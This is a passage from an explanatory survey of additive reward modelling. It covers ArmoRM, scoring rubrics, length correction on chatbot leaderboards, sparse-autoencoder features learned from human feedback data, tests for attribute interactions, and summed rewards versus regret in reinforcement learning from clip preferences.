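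*reward-lens* (2026) traces how the gap between two answers' scores builds up through the 32 layers of ArmoRM and of Skywork, a reward model with a single score. In Skywork, the gap reaches half its final size only about 90 percent of the way through, whatever the type of comparison. In ArmoRM, it reaches that point earlier on average, and at very different depths for different pairs. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's gate and multiple ratings, but other explanations are possible because it compares only one model of each kind and the two were trained on different data.

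Later systems still use attributes but rely less on summing their scores. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one shared network with a separate output for each attribute and another for overall preference, so the overall score doesn't have to be a sum of the attribute scores. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) feeds a Bradley-Terry reward model both the text and a set of structured features.

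*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) addresses the cost of the ratings. Its model predicts human-readable attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and computes the reward from them. Having annotators rate every attribute of every pair would be too expensive, so the method requests the ratings with the highest expected information gain. According to the paper, this improves the attribute predictions without making the preference predictions worse.

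### Rubrics and written principles

Some developers skip the fitting and write the weights themselves in a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, each worth some number of points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 6 points for the warning, 3 for advice to ask a pharmacist and 1 for staying under 50 words. Answer A would get 9 points and answer B would get 1.

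This is an additive score with yes-or-no features, so each feature adds its points regardless of the others. An answer that calls ibuprofen always safe and then recommends asking a pharmacist still earns 3 points. If the writer wants that recommendation to count only when the rest of the answer is correct, accuracy has to become a context feature. The writer can't use the axioms to show that the weights are right, but can use the repaired axiom to check each pair of criteria.

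*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts written principles from existing comparisons and has language models check how well the principles explain those comparisons. Developers can read the principles to look for biases in the data. But a list of principles isn't yet an additive score, because it doesn't specify how to weigh one principle against another.

### Correcting a leaderboard for style

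On public chatbot leaderboards, people may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. A common correction adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model. With length as the only style term, it becomes

H(A, B) = σ(s(P) − s(Q) + γ(length of A − length of B)),

where chatbot P wrote answer A, chatbot Q wrote answer B, and s is each chatbot's score. LMArena, the best-known of these leaderboards, publishes rankings with a correction of this kind.

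Suppose that P beats Q 60 percent of the time, a gap of 0.41, and that P's answers are one unit longer on average. If γ is 0.3, length accounts for most of the gap, leaving 0.11. At equal length, P would win about 53 percent of the time.

This assumes that extra length is worth the same whatever it contains. If P's answers are longer because they include warnings like the one about ibuprofen, the correction takes away credit that P deserves. The measure of length also matters. Some analysts might prefer to divide the difference in length by the total length of the two answers. This gives 0.5 for a 30-word answer against a 10-word one, 0.5 for a 90-word answer against the 30-word one, and 0.8 for the 90-word answer against the 10-word one. The first two values add up to 1 rather than 0.8, so this length term can't be written as a difference between two scores, one for each answer.

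### Features found in the data

Go and colleagues could only find effects of features they had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm propose the features. They embedded both answers in each pair and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few features from a larger set, on these differences. It learned 32 features, with about four active per pair. A language model named each feature by looking at pairs where that feature was strong. Finally, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

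They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. They removed these because they expected correctness to dominate the comparisons, and embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method is therefore better suited to comparing the ibuprofen answers on tone than on accuracy.

The features predicted people's choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, while an ordinary reward model scored 0.766. They achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84 percent of the improvement from using the full embeddings. So some of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from reducing the embeddings to a few features, but more of it seems to come from relying on embeddings and a linear formula. Interactions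 between features and information missing from the embeddings could each explain part of that larger loss.

This model is not strictly a difference of scores, because the autoencoder sets small differences to zero. Two answers can each tie with a third on some feature and still differ from each other on it. This resembles the interviewees who ignored small differences between patients, and it can break the chain rules in the same way.

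Some features have large effects. On LMArena, an answer was 31 percentage points less likely to win if it refused the request, and 19 points more likely if it had headings, lists and bold text. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to repair the data by reversing the recorded choice in up to 1,000 comparisons where people had voted against a refusal, often for unsafe content. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46 percent on a safety test, up from 9 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Its other abilities didn't measurably change. The same edit changed the leaderboard scores of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points.

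They also fitted separate weights for individual annotators, which is close to what Cousins and colleagues did in their kidney study. Annotators varied most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred them. Learning this one weight from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions by up to 1.1 percent.

Unlike the kidney experiments, the language model experiments give some evidence on whether the features match people's reasons. In one dataset, annotators had explained some of their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. The difference shows that the features are relevant, but not that people add them up.

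*SparseRM* (2025) instead uses features inside the language model. It selects those that best separate preferred from rejected answers and computes a single reward from them. For a dataset about truthfulness, the selected features include ones labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". A developer can read these labels, but can't assume that a writer could change one feature without changing the others.

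### Do attributes interact when people judge text?

None of these systems tests additivity directly. Go and colleagues cite two 2023 studies as evidence that linear combinations of features predict people's judgments accurately. As with the kidney data, accurate predictions don't rule out interactions between features.

Some results look like interactions but have other explanations. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. These datasets differ in their annotators as well as their prompts, so the reversal could be a disagreement between groups of annotators. In another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers attribute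 this to sustainability being irrelevant to those prompts. If so, its weight depends on the prompt. A gate like ArmoRM's could represent that dependence, but a fixed linear score could not.

In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven judges agreed about the attributes of two answers but not about which was better. All seven found the first more hedged and the second more direct, but two preferred the first overall and five preferred the second. Additive scores with different weights for each judge would explain this. Detecting an interaction between features takes at least four combinations of them, so a single pair of answers can't reveal one.

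When options do come as a list of features, researchers routinely test for interactions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, each described by three attributes. One interaction, between a focus on safety and government authority, was statistically significant in one of the models (p = 0.03) but small compared with the effects of the attributes. The paper concludes that an additive model is a reasonable approximation. People also chose the first proposal 55.8 percent of the time, which violates complementarity and corresponds to a bias b of about 0.23 in the model with a term for position.

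A similar test for chatbot answers would need four versions of the ibuprofen answer, accurate or wrong and formal or cheerful, all of about the same length. If accuracy and tone don't interact, people should choose the cheerful version over the formal one equally often whether both are accurate or both are wrong. With about 200 choices for each comparison, a difference between 50 and 60 percent would be twice its standard error. The experimenter would have to give both comparisons to the same people and use many prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

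### Adding up rewards over time

A parallel assumption appears when people compare sequences of actions, such as two short clips of a robot. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard model, in which the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps:

H(a, b) = σ(sum of rewards in a − sum of rewards in b).

The paper proves that if the learned reward matches the judge's preferences perfectly for clips of any length, the best behaviour under that reward is also best for the judge.

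One can treat each step as a feature and use the same function for all of them. The theorems of Cousins and colleagues don't cover this case. An experimenter usually can't change one step and keep the rest the same, because the first action determines the situation in which the second is taken.

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people judge clips by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, rather than by total reward. Suppose a delivery robot starts four steps from its goal and loses 1 point for each step. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the standard model predicts that people choose each half the time. Most people would presumably prefer the first, which has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 6, because the robot has used three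 steps and is now seven steps from the goal instead of four. In an experiment with a delivery game on a grid, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did.

In this example, regret is itself a sum over steps, since each step away from the goal adds 2. A learner could therefore fit people's choices with a sum whose terms measure how much worse each step was than the best alternative. A developer who used those terms as rewards would be training the robot on the wrong quantity.
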